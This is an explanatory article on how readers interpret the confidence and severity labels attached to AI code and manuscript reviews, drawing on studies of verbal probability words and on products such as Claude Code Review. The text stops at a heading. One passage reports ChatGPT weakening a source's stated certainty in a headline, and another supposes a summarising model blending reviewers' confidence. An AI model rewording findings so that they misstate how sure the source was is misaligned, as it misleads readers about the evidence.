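# How users interpret the confidence and severity words attached to AI critiques

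## What a labelled objection tells a reader

Many AI systems that review software code, scientific manuscripts and written arguments attach words to their objections so that readers can sort them. A confidence word, such as "possibly" or "likely", indicates how probable it is that the objection is right. Psychologists call these words verbal probability expressions. A severity word, such as "critical", "major" or "nit" (programmers' slang for a trivial complaint), indicates how much harm the fault would do or how urgently it needs fixing. A labelled objection has at least one confidence or severity word.

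AI review is already routine in some places. OpenAI's code reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that someone reviews before it is merged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting.

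In a typical comment from its documentation, the code-review tool CodeAnt AI flags a program that reads responses in JSON, a standard text format for data. The program looks for formatting marks around a response before trimming blank space, so some responses fail to parse and get a default result of "LOW". The tool suggests trimming first and tags the comment "possible bug". It also gives every issue one of four severities, from Critical ("Must fix before merging") to Low ("Optional"), so a programmer might see "possible bug" next to "High". It is hard to tell whether "possible" expresses doubt about this particular issue or is just part of a fixed category name.

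Kim and colleagues print a longer comment that an AI reviewer wrote about a manuscript on simulating molecules. One step of the method solves an equation that becomes unstable when the stored training examples are too similar. The AI reviewer objected that the simulation "can fail unpredictably" in that case, and called the missing safeguard "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail". The comment has no tags, so the reader has to pick the hedge ("can") and the severity words ("material", "not a minor") out of ordinary sentences.

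### Four things to take from a label

A reader could take any of four things from comments like these:

- the probability that the objection is right (p)
- the loss if it is right and everyone ignores it (L)
- the basis for the judgement
- the action that the reviewer wants

The comment on the molecular simulation covers all four. Its basis is unusually good because the AI reviewer quoted the paper's source code, ran a small reproduction that crashed, and cited the software library's warning. The suggested action is to stabilise the calculation or report how stable it was in the published runs.

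The word "can" leaves open how often the simulation would break. A reader might mistake it for doubt about the objection, but the AI reviewer had little doubt that the safeguard was missing. The uncertainty about frequency belongs in L, since a fault that rarely does damage has a smaller expected loss. Security ratings deliberately include the same kind of uncertainty in severity. *Use Claude Security*, Anthropic's guide to a vulnerability scanner, defines a Critical flaw as one that anyone can exploit over the network without a login, and a Low one as needing special conditions outside the attacker's control. Neither rating indicates whether the scanner has found a real flaw.

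Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms, by humans and by AI, of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged first whether a criticism was correct, then, if it was, how significant it was, and then, if it was at least marginally significant, whether the evidence for it was sufficient. These judgments correspond roughly to p, L and basis. There was reason to separate them, because the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

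An objection can also be complete except for a requested action. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) breaks reviews into single points and records the recommended action in its own field, which is empty when a reviewer names a problem but proposes nothing. A separate field grades each point as Essential, Recommended or Minor, depending on whether the reviewed paper's conclusions hold without the change.

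When a review has no explicit grades, someone has to infer them from the prose. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) infers them for an AI review of a safety benchmark with 250 harmful tasks. The review noted that this left only 12 or 13 tasks for each combination of category and website, "raising concerns about statistical robustness". The study classed the concern as major and as decisive for the reviewed paper, partly because it affected every per-category result. An author skimming the review could easily read "raising concerns" as milder than that.

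### The labels in Claude Code Review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a service called Code Review within its programming tool Claude Code. Several AI agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and the service posts their findings as comments on the relevant lines. Each finding gets one of three labels, which Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation defines as follows.

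| Label | Anthropic's definition | What the definition covers |
|---|---|---|
| Important | "A bug that should be fixed before merging" | Action, with severity implied |
| Nit | "A minor issue, worth fixing but not blocking" | Severity and action |
| Pre-existing | A bug that was already in the code before this pull request | Origin of the bug |

The October 2026 version of the documentation keeps all three names. Anthropic calls them severity levels, though Pre-existing applies to old bugs whether they are trivial or disastrous. None of the three expresses a probability. A programmer who sees "Important" learns that the bug, if it is real, should hold up the merge, but this is only advice because findings never block a merge by themselves.

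The service deals with doubt before it posts anything. A verification step checks each candidate finding against how the code behaves and discards those that look like false positives. The posted findings don't show how close they came to being discarded. A reader who wants the basis for a finding can open a collapsed section headed "Why this was flagged", which explains the problem and how Claude verified it.

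Anthropic's *Code Review* plugin, a separate product with a similar name, scores its confidence in each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those that reach 80. The programmer can tell that a posted comment met the threshold but doesn't see its score. When a programmer runs a review locally in Claude Code, the effort setting also affects which findings appear. At "low", Claude reports only the findings it is most confident in, while higher settings give broader coverage. The same sort of comment therefore deserves a bit less trust at a higher setting, but its wording doesn't show this.

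The severity words are not fixed either. A team can write its own definition of Important into a file called REVIEW.md, and Anthropic suggests a much narrower one for prototypes or documentation. In June 2026, Anthropic's help-centre article *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* called the top level "Normal", with the same red marker and definition. The service's machine-readable output still counts Important findings under the key "normal". Someone who saw "Normal" without the definition would probably not guess that it meant a bug to fix before merging.

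Several other tools also grade severity but not probability. In May, GitHub (2026) added High, Medium and Low labels to its Copilot reviewer's comments. Qodo uses the same three levels by default and lets teams rename them. CodeRabbit has five, ending in "Info" for comments that need no action. An earlier CodeRabbit scheme put "Potential issue" beside the severity, so one comment could carry both "Potential issue" and "Critical". The current scheme replaces "Potential issue" with a subject badge, such as "Functional Correctness". Proofreader, a checker for mathematical proofs with a page at Vanderbilt University, lists issues by severity and comes with a single general warning that it can flag correct results and miss real flaws.

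Some tools show both confidence and severity. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* includes a template for GitHub in which each posted comment ends with a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a priority between P0 and P3. The version for GitLab, another code-hosting site, prints the confidence but omits the priority. OpenAI's ready-made service posts only P0 and P1 issues on GitHub, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. The report format in Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, which covers a security plugin, includes a severity and a confidence for every finding, while Anthropic's managed Claude Security service lists severity, evidence and "Why Claude believes it", with no confidence field.

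### When an objection is worth checking

What a reader needs from the labels depends on the decision in front of them, which is usually whether to spend time on the objection at all. Let c be the cost of checking. A reader who ignores the objection risks an expected loss of p × L. A reader who checks pays c for certain and, if the check settles the matter, avoids that loss. So it makes sense to investigate when

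p × L > c

or, put differently, when p is greater than c / L. (L here is net of the cost of the repair, which someone has to pay anyway.)

Suppose checking an objection takes 1 hour, and missing a real flaw would lose the reader 10 hours. Checking is then worthwhile if the objection has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the AI reviewer writes "possibly", a reader who takes the word to mean 5% expects to lose half an hour by ignoring the objection, and so ignores it. A reader who takes it to mean 50% expects to lose five hours, and so checks. Readers do differ this much in how they interpret some confidence words.

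People also disagree about severity words, which enter the rule in the same way. If the reader at 5% had taken the severity word to mean a loss of 100 hours, the threshold would have dropped to 1% and this reader would have checked. Because the rule multiplies p by L, a reader can misjudge both and still make a sensible decision. Misreadings also matter much less when the stakes are far from the threshold. With a loss of 1,000 hours, readers at 5% and at 50% both investigate.

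Good evidence makes an objection more credible and easier to check, since a reader can rerun a supplied test in minutes. Including that evidence may help the reader more than choosing the label more carefully.

Trębacz and colleagues apply a fuller version of the rule on the sender's side, to decide which findings a tool should show in the first place. In their formula the value of a finding is the probability that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of human verification, minus the probability that it is incorrect times the cost of a false alarm. If F is the cost of a false alarm, a finding is worth showing when

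p > (c + F) / (L + F)

With the invented numbers above and F = 1 hour, the threshold rises from 10% to 2/11, about 18%.

This makes a single confidence cut-off look questionable. If a score of 80 meant a probability of 80%, then with c = 1 and L = 10 a false alarm would have to do 35 hours of damage to justify the cut-off. With L = 100, it would have to do far more. A cut-off on confidence alone will therefore drop some unlikely but very serious objections that a reader would have wanted to see. The argument for such a cut-off is that false alarms do damage beyond the hour they waste. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a noisy reviewer, and they accepted missing somewhat more bugs in return for less noise. They don't say how large F is in practice.

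### Calibration, validity and what the sender meant

A reader's p is useful only if it is related to how often such objections are right. The validity rate of a confidence word is the share of objections carrying that word that are correct. If a tool marks 200 objections "possibly" and 60 of them hold up (invented numbers again), the tool's validity rate for "possibly" is 30%. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that are correct. A well-calibrated reviewer is right about 80 times in 100 when it states 80%. Both measures describe groups of objections, so whether one objection turns out right or wrong can't show that "30%" was a mistake.

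A raw confidence score may not be calibrated. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) gives one reason, based on models that revise code, a task related to critiquing it. Most of what such a model writes is routine, so a single score for the whole output hides the few uncertain edits. Scores for smaller parts of the output had lower calibration error.

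Most published figures for AI critiques cover a whole tool and don't separate its findings by confidence word. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers. Human experts checked 316 of the mistakes it flagged and found that 83.2% were real. The figure is higher for security flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Claude models as of November 2, 2026, and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard. These are a minority of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity ones for reporting, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The count of valid findings also includes duplicates and "won't fix" cases, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains. A "won't fix" bug has a p of 1 because it is real, but its L may be very small if, for example,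 nobody can normally reach the faulty code, and its maintainers are unlikely to repair it.

Users' reactions don't reliably show how often an AI reviewer's objections are valid. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers at the company marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't show how many findings they checked. The service's thumbs-down button also covers findings that are "wrong or noisy", so a click may mean that the user thought a finding was false or just not worth raising. Trębacz and colleagues found that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's reviewer, but a programmer may ignore a correct but minor objection or act on a mistaken one.

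A label conveys what its sender intended only if the reader's p and L match the sender's. For the label to be worth acting on, the sender's p and L also have to match the facts. One match can hold without the other. Suppose a tool uses "possibly" to mean 50%, its users read it as 50%, and only 5% of those objections are right. The users understand the tool correctly but waste their time. If they had read it as 5% instead, they would have misunderstood the tool but been better off. An experiment can't distinguish these cases if it records only what readers think a word means, or only whether they acted well.

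The harm a bug would cause (L) is harder to check than the probability that it is real (p). An expert can often establish whether a bug is real, but once someone has fixed it, any estimate of the harm it would have caused is mostly a guess.

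## What probabilities people read into confidence words

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote in an estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

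Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This may have troubled Kent more than the chairman's misreading did, because the Board had worked on the text together without noticing that its members disagreed about what it meant.

A reader's numeric reading of a confidence word is the probability they take it to express. Researchers have collected numeric readings from analysts, doctors, students and the general public, but none of the studies in this section used AI critiques. Their results apply to AI critiques only if people read "likely" in an AI critique of code much as they read it in a forecast or a diagnosis. That assumption seems reasonable for the broad pattern but less so for exact percentages.

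### Kent's chart and the CIA survey

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to solve the problem with a chart. They began by choosing 11 phrases and attaching odds to each, but decided that such fine distinctions went beyond the evidence and that readers would miss them anyway. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five grades between certainty and impossibility, each with a central figure and an approximate range:

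- almost certain: 93% (87% to 99%)
- probable: 75% (63% to 87%)
- chances about even: 50% (40% to 60%)
- probably not: 30% (20% to 40%)
- almost certainly not: 7% (2% to 12%)

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted to ban modifiers in front of it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility". Some colleagues liked the chart, others laughed at it, and Kent gave up on making it an official legend (a table that defines each word in a scale).

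Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. For each of 41 probability phrases, respondents picked a probability from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, or marked the phrase "Not Applicable". Wark counted a phrase as having a consensus if at least 70% of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. Only 16 phrases met that threshold. The table compares some of the results with Kent's chart and his list of accepted synonyms.

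| Phrase | Kent's meaning | Analysts' most common reading | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' most common reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 93% | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Highly likely | 93% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Probably | 75% | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| Likely | 75% | 70% | 83% | Not asked |
| Unlikely | 30% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| May | No odds | 50% | 73% | Not asked |
| Might | No odds | 50% | 66% | 50% |
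| Could | No odds | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Possibly | No odds | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Serious possibility | Ruled out | 60% | 49% | 70% |

Nearly everyone agreed on what probability "almost certainly" meant, but they agreed much less on "could" and words like "possibly" or the "possible" in CodeAnt AI's "possible bug" tag. Analysts' answers for "serious possibility" ranged from about 25% to 95%, with two separate peaks, so the Board's confusion in 1951 was not unusual.

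Policy officers generally chose lower numbers than analysts, except for "serious possibility". People who write estimates and people who use them can therefore differ in a consistent direction, and averaging over many readers wouldn't remove that gap. The survey was informal, and Wark admits that colleagues in the same office may have compared answers, which would make agreement look stronger than it was.

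### Stable averages and scattered readers

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) compiled the average probabilities people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and the studies differed in their questions, instructions and contexts. Even so, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly across studies. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

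As a rule of thumb, adding "very" roughly halves the distance between a group's average reading and the nearer end of the scale. A group that reads "likely" as 70% on average should read "very likely" as about 85%, and one that reads "unlikely" as 20% should read "very unlikely" as about 10%.

People rank probability words more consistently than they assign numbers to them. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked medical professionals to put percentages on 12 expressions for the chance that a patient has a given symptom. Physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values. An earlier study had covered seven of the expressions, and participants in the two studies ranked those seven identically but gave them different percentages.

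In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found that people usually place positive words such as "likely" closer to 50% than their negative counterparts. Wark's analysts fit this pattern, putting "likely" at 70% and "unlikely" at 20%.

People can disagree widely about the probability a word conveys even when the average answer is stable. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, asked 43 Norwegian psychology students what probability a speaker has in mind when saying "It is possible that the laptop battery will last 3 hours". The mean was 52.6% and the standard deviation was 17.9 points. The standard error of the mean is 17.9 / √43, or about 2.7 points, so another class of similar students would probably give a similar mean. But if the answers were roughly bell-shaped, two students picked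 at random would differ by about 20 points on average. An individual reader of an AI critique may therefore interpret its confidence label as a probability far from the mean.

The general public agrees no more closely on what these words mean. Mauboussin and Mauboussin (2018), in *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*, repeated Kent's exercise with people from outside the intelligence world. About 1,700 respondents assigned probabilities to 23 words and phrases shown in random order, according to a reprint in The Youth Times (2018). Collins, in *Words of estimative probability*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely", from 20% to 80% for "real possibility", and from 90% to 100% even for "always". Women tended to assign somewhat higher probabilities to the phrases than men did.

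Some of this scatter comes from rounding. More than 5,000 people have taken Adam Kucharski's online quiz (Thimons, 2026, *Tidy Tuesday*). More than half of their estimates were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5 (Kucharski, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). But rounding to the nearest 10 moves an answer by at most 5 points, so it can't explain a range of 60 points. The quiz also asked people, without using numbers, which of two phrases conveys the higher probability. Nobody ranked "almost no chance" above "will happen", but people split almost evenly over "could happen" and "might happen".

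How much the scatter matters depends on the decision. Suppose a check takes 1 hour (c in the rule p > c / L). A reader who takes "real possibility" as 20% will check if the loss is more than 5 hours, and one who takes it as 80% will check if the loss is more than 1 hour 15 minutes. They act differently only when the loss falls between those two figures, so both would investigate a fault that could lose them a week. For "likely", the range is narrower, from about 1 hour 7 minutes to 1 hour 49 minutes.

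People also underestimate how much others vary in their reading of these words. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of the field, attributes this finding to Brun and Teigen (1988) and Amer and colleagues (1994). The finding would explain why the Board of National Estimates approved 28 earlier estimates without anyone asking what the phrases meant. A programmer who feels sure what "possibly" means has little reason to look up a tool's definition, and two programmers can discuss the same comment without finding out that one takes the word to mean 20% and the other 60%.

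### Vagueness within one reader

Surveys that ask for a single number miss a second kind of imprecision. Someone who answers "70%" for "likely" may think 65% and 80% also fit. Psychologists represent this imprecision with a membership function, a curve that shows how well each probability from 0 to 1 fits a given word for a given person.

Budescu and Wallsten (1995), in *Processing Linguistic Probabilities*, explain how to measure how well different probabilities fit a word such as "likely". The researcher shows a person two spinners with different shares of their area coloured, such as 60% and 80%. The person indicates which spinner better matches "likely", and how much better. After many such pairs, the researcher can calculate a score for each probability, from 0 if it doesn't fit the word at all to 1 if it fits best. Asking people to rate each probability directly is quicker and gives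 similar results.

Here is an invented membership function for one reader's "likely":

| Probability | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership score | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The peak, 70%, is one natural summary of what the word means to this reader. Another is the average of the probabilities weighted by their scores:

(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.6 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 0.71

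A weighted standard deviation measures how vague "likely" is, and here it is about 11 points. The word's range can also be found by setting a threshold for a good enough fit. For this reader, "likely" covers 60% to 80% at a threshold of 0.5, but only 70% at 0.9.

The 0.6 in the table means that 60% is a passable but imperfect example of "likely", not that there is a 60% chance the speaker had 60% in mind. The scores are not probabilities, so they needn't add up to 1.

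Most of the functions that Budescu and Wallsten describe have a single peak and cover a wide range of probabilities. A sizeable minority only rise as the probability approaches 100%, for high-probability words, or only fall as it moves away from 0%, for low-probability words. The few narrow functions generally belong to phrases such as "toss-up" and "even odds". People give similar answers when they repeat the task, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why most of the functions are wide.

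Budescu and Wallsten assume that people keep a word's whole vague range of probabilities in mind until they have to act, and then narrow it. They write that "one can have imprecise opinions, but one cannot take imprecise actions." They offer this as a reasonable starting point, not a result. If it's right, a programmer might check one objection marked "likely" and skip another with the same stakes because they settled on a different point in the range each time, even though their understanding of the word hadn't changed.

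The claim in an objection can also be vague. Budescu and Wallsten contrast a precise event, a noon temperature above 75°F, with a vague one, a "warm" noon. They argue that a precise probability of a vague event is meaningless. By the same reasoning, someone can test "This possibly crashes on empty input", but "This is possibly confusing" doesn't specify how confused a reader would have to be. Replacing "possibly" with "40%" wouldn't make the second comment clearer, and it would be hard to work out a validity rate for such comments.

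### The trouble with "possible"

Kent described two uses of "possible". The first covers anything that is neither impossible nor certain, however unlikely. The second, from ordinary speech, often means a fairly low probability, "say anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent".

Surveys can blur the difference between an even chance and no estimate at all. The most common answer for "possibly" in Wark's survey was 50%, but when a respondent marked several adjacent figures, Wark recorded their mean. Wark would have recorded Kent's range for "possible", 10% to 90%, as 50%. Some respondents recorded at 50% may have meant "about as likely as not", while others meant "I can't tell you". The second group might still want to check a serious objection, but they would have learned almost nothing about the probability p from the word.

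Juanchich and colleagues showed people how often various outcomes had occurred and asked them to complete a statement, rather than asking what probability a statement conveyed. In one experiment, 50 people saw a bar chart of laptop batteries that had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Most batteries fell in the middle of that range, and only about 5% reached 3.5 hours. The participants then filled the gap in this sentence: "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours". They did the same for a diet and for a pair of jeans that shrinks in the wash.

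When the sentence began "It is possible", between 73% and 77% of participants chose the highest value available across the three products, and most added the optional modifier "up to". When it began "It is certain", between 76% and 80% chose the lowest value, usually with "at least". So people used "possible" for an outcome that occurred about 5% of the time, though the Norwegian students read the word as about 53% in a similar sentence.

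"Possible" does not seem to simply mean "rare". In a test with 59 students, 89% chose the highest value on a chart for "possible" when that value was the rarest outcome, and 78% did when it was the most common. Frequency did make some difference in another experiment, where the chart had a peak at each end. When the peak at the high end was taller, 90% chose the highest value, compared with 54% when the peak at the low end was taller.

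The pattern changed when the outcomes had no natural order. When students were told that 65% of the cars in a prize draw were black, 20% grey, 10% red and 5% white, most named black as a "possible" colour. People seem to use the word for the top of the range when the outcomes are quantities, but they don't use it for rare outcomes in general.

This matters when an objection mentions an amount. Suppose an AI reviewer writes, "It is possible that this bug will delete 1,000 records." If the reviewer means a worst case with a 5% chance, that case adds 50 records to the expected loss. A reader who takes "possible" to mean 50% will add 500. Including "in the worst case" or "up to" would make it clear that the number is an upper limit. But the experiments tested how people complete such sentences, so it is less clear how often readers recognise a worst case when someone else has written it.

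### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

Readers can assign the same probability to two phrases and still make different decisions based on them. "There is a chance that the patch will work" draws attention to the patch working, while "It is doubtful that the patch will work" draws attention to it failing. Psychologists call this difference directionality.

Teigen describes a simple test of whether a phrase points towards an event or away from it, in which people continue a sentence with a reason. They complete "She has a chance of winning because" with her strengths, and "It is uncertain that she will win because" with her opponent's. A phrase's direction is separate from how high a probability it conveys. "A slight possibility" is low but still points towards the event, while "not completely certain" can describe something that will probably happen. Speakers also choose a direction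 based on whether their estimate has risen or fallen. They tend to call a probability that has risen from 30% to 60% "probable", and one that has dropped from 90% to 60% "not certain".

Two phrases that people read as about the same probability can lead to different decisions. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun (1999), which Teigen's review summarises, participants advised a woman on whether to try a new migraine treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" that it would help recommended it, compared with only a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People read both phrases as a probability of about 30% to 35%. Among participants given only numbers, 58% were in favour.

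The rule for deciding when to check an objection gives the same decision whenever p, the cost and the loss are the same. Yet the migraine result suggests that, even at the same p, programmers would be more inclined to look into "There is some possibility that this is a bug" than "It is quite uncertain that this is a bug". This can be rational, because a reader may reasonably guess that someone who writes the first sentence wants the code checked and someone who writes the second is inclined to let it go. That guess is less safe with an AI reviewer if the phrasing doesn't reflect such a preference.

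Direction also affects how people combine opinions. Teigen reports that when two financial advisers call a rise in a stock "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely". When both call it "not completely certain", people give a lower estimate. This could matter for tools that run several AI reviewers over the same code and show the user all their comments. If two reviewers each write "I'm not completely certain this is safe", the user might be more inclined to check the code. If they each write "I'm not completely certain this is a bug", the user might be less inclined to check, even if both reviewers think a bug is more likely than not.

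### What the reader already believes

Budescu and Wallsten assume that people use what they know about an event when they interpret a word for its probability. If so, the event's base rate, meaning how often such things happen, should raise or lower the probability they read into the word. A programmer who hardly ever sees timing bugs but sees missing error checks every week might read "possibly a timing bug" as 5% and "possibly a missing error check" as 50%.

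Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, provide some evidence that prior beliefs affect the probabilities people read into confidence words, although they didn't set out to study base rates. In one experiment, 481 people read two forecasts by a climate scientist and estimated how likely each was to come true. With the wording "It is certain that", they gave an average of 61.6% to a 20% fall in precipitation in Africa within a decade and 73.5% to a rise in temperature in Australia. Without a certainty phrase, the averages were 57.7% and 69.3%. Changing the topic therefore moved the estimate by about 12 points, while adding "It is certain that" moved it by only about 4. Teigen and Juanchich suggest that the temperature forecast fitted better with what people already believed about global warming.

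Participants in that experiment judged how likely the event was, not what the scientist meant. In an earlier experiment, people judged the probability implied by another expert's "It is certain" forecast about sea levels, and the average was 89.7%. The forecasts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they illustrate how a reader of any labelled objection can understand that the reviewer is claiming 90% and still believe 60%. Only the 90% is a numeric reading of the label, but the reader should use the 60% as p when deciding whether to check, and that estimate should take the reviewer's track record into account.

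Different fields can also attach very different numbers to the same word because the events they deal with differ in frequency. Teigen cites a health authority's scale that calls medical risks "high" above 1% and "low" only below 0.01%. Students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40% to 50%, and "low risk" to mean 5% to 10%. A tool built by security specialists could similarly confuse people who don't share their sense of what is common. The seriousness of an event can also change how people interpret these words, regardless of its frequency.

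Some evidence suggests that context effects are small. Mosteller and Youtz describe them as mild, and Wark found that the most common reading of a phrase changed by no more than 10 points when it appeared in a sentence from an intelligence report. But Wark tried only one sentence for each phrase, which is a weak test because an effect of base rates would show up in a comparison between common and rare events.

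### Objections without a confidence word

Many AI objections carry no confidence word. "This function fails on empty input" is a plain assertion, and none of the labels in Claude Code Review adds a probability to it. In nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich often found that a plain assertion came across as more sure than one marked "certain".

In one study, 301 people rated everyday statements on a scale from 1 ("Needs checking") to 4 ("Does not need checking"). Each person saw only one version of each statement. "Jack owns two cars" averaged 3.24, but "Jack surely owns two cars" averaged 2.29. Across the seven statements the researchers could analyse, 65% of ratings for plain versions were on the accepting side of the scale, compared with 43% for versions with words such as "definitely" or "I am certain". This is probably because people don't usually vouch for something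 unless there is some doubt about it.

Words of certainty can also suggest that the speaker is guessing. In another study's story, Jack wakes in the night and asks Jill the time. When she answered "It is three o'clock", 70% of participants thought she had checked, compared with 38% for "It is certainly three o'clock" and 28% for "I am certain it is three o'clock". In a similar story about the strength of a drink, "I am certain" again had the lowest figure, but "it is certainly" had about the same figure as the plain answer.

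"I am certain" did fairly badly throughout. "It is certain" sometimes did better than a plain statement, especially when experts were predicting the future. In one comparison, 70% of participants thought a political scientist who said "it is certain" that a candidate would win was more likely to be right than a colleague who made a plain prediction. With "I am certain", the figure fell to 42%. This gap almost disappeared in one later replication, so its size is doubtful.

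With quantities, "certain" has the same "at least" meaning seen in the battery experiments. If Henry made five errors in a test, people judge "It is certain that Henry made four errors" more correct than "Henry made four errors". A programmer might take "It is certain that three tests fail" to mean three or more.

If these results hold for AI reviewers, readers may take assertions without confidence words as facts that the tool has checked, and so accept some that they would have questioned if the tool had written "I am certain". That would be fine if the tool had tested its findings, but it would lead to overreliance (accepting wrong output) if the tool was only guessing.

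These findings may not apply to code review, for two reasons. First, the statements about Jack's cars were small talk, which people rarely have cause to doubt, whereas a programmer may already be wary of an AI reviewer. Second, raters never saw the plain and marked versions of a statement together, whereas a review often lists marked and unmarked comments together. Teigen and Juanchich suggest that some people who see both kinds of statement side by side infer that the unmarked one is not certain. A comment with no confidence word could therefore seem like an established fact on its own, but like a weaker claim directly below one marked "certain".

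## What AI models mean by the confidence words they use

There are two ways to define what an AI model means by "likely." One is the word's dictionary value, which is the probability the model gives when asked what "likely" means. The other is its validity rate, which is how often the model is right when it uses the word.

Someone deciding whether to check an objection needs the validity rate. Researchers have measured dictionary values more often, probably because doing so takes only a short prompt. Most work on validity rates uses exam or trivia questions instead of objections.

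### The number a model gives for a word

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions, ranging from "impossible" to "certain", conveys. Each model answered ten times per expression with a number from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the averages with the human norms that Mosteller and Youtz compiled.

On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and closely matched them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. This word also varied most from model to model. The gap between models and people depends on which human estimates are used. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several older studies and got about 46% for "possible", which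 would shrink the gap from 14 points to 5.

Models gave higher numbers than people did for both positive words ("likely", "probable") and negative ones ("unlikely", "improbable"). People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, so the models were roughly 5 points higher per word. The shift was about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones. Petridis and colleagues call this difference suggestive, because it was borderline statistically significant and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers. Both the overall shift and this difference are small compared with how much human readers differ.

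Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but several of the stronger models varied more on "possible" when they had to give reasons. The explanations also revealed some odd mistakes. When GPT-OSS-20B had to explain "almost certain", it once estimated how often the text of the question would appear in ordinary writing, and answered 1%.

Another test had models convert a number to a word and back. The model received a number, such as 83, and named a word for it. In a separate query, it gave a number for that word. The error is the distance between the two numbers. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, so a useful mapping must have an average error below 25. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Some error is unavoidable because a few words have to cover the whole scale. If a model uses k evenly spaced values,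 each covers a range of 100/k points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its width, or 25/k. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different values, so its minimum error was about 1.7.

Four small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B) were off by more than 25 points. The confidence words in a review tool that runs on a small model to save money may therefore have no stable meaning. The test covers words on their own, so even a large model that turns 83% into "very likely" on request doesn't necessarily start from a number when it writes "very likely" in a code review.

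### When a model reads someone else's hedge

In some review tools, one model merges or rewrites the objections of others, so it has to interpret their confidence words. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and 10 models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. When nobody could know whether the statement was true, as in this example, seven of the models matched the typical human answer better than individual people did.

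The researchers then switched to general-knowledge statements, some true and some false. The truth of a statement shouldn't affect what the speaker meant by "likely". But the six best models gave readings that averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

Belem and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages that had the same structure and called their findings "probable". The first headline said that scientists "conclude" that human activity drives climate change. The second, about a supposed link between vaccines and autism, said that a study "suggests" a "possible link". The weaker wording about vaccines is better for readers, but it misreports how sure the scientists in the passage were.

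The same thing could happen in a review. If one model marks a fault "probable" and a second, more doubtful model summarises it as "possible", the user sees one word that blends two opinions. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the bias may have changed. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found other effects of context. Models diverged from people when prompts involved gendered roles or were in Chinese.

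### How often a model is right when it uses a word

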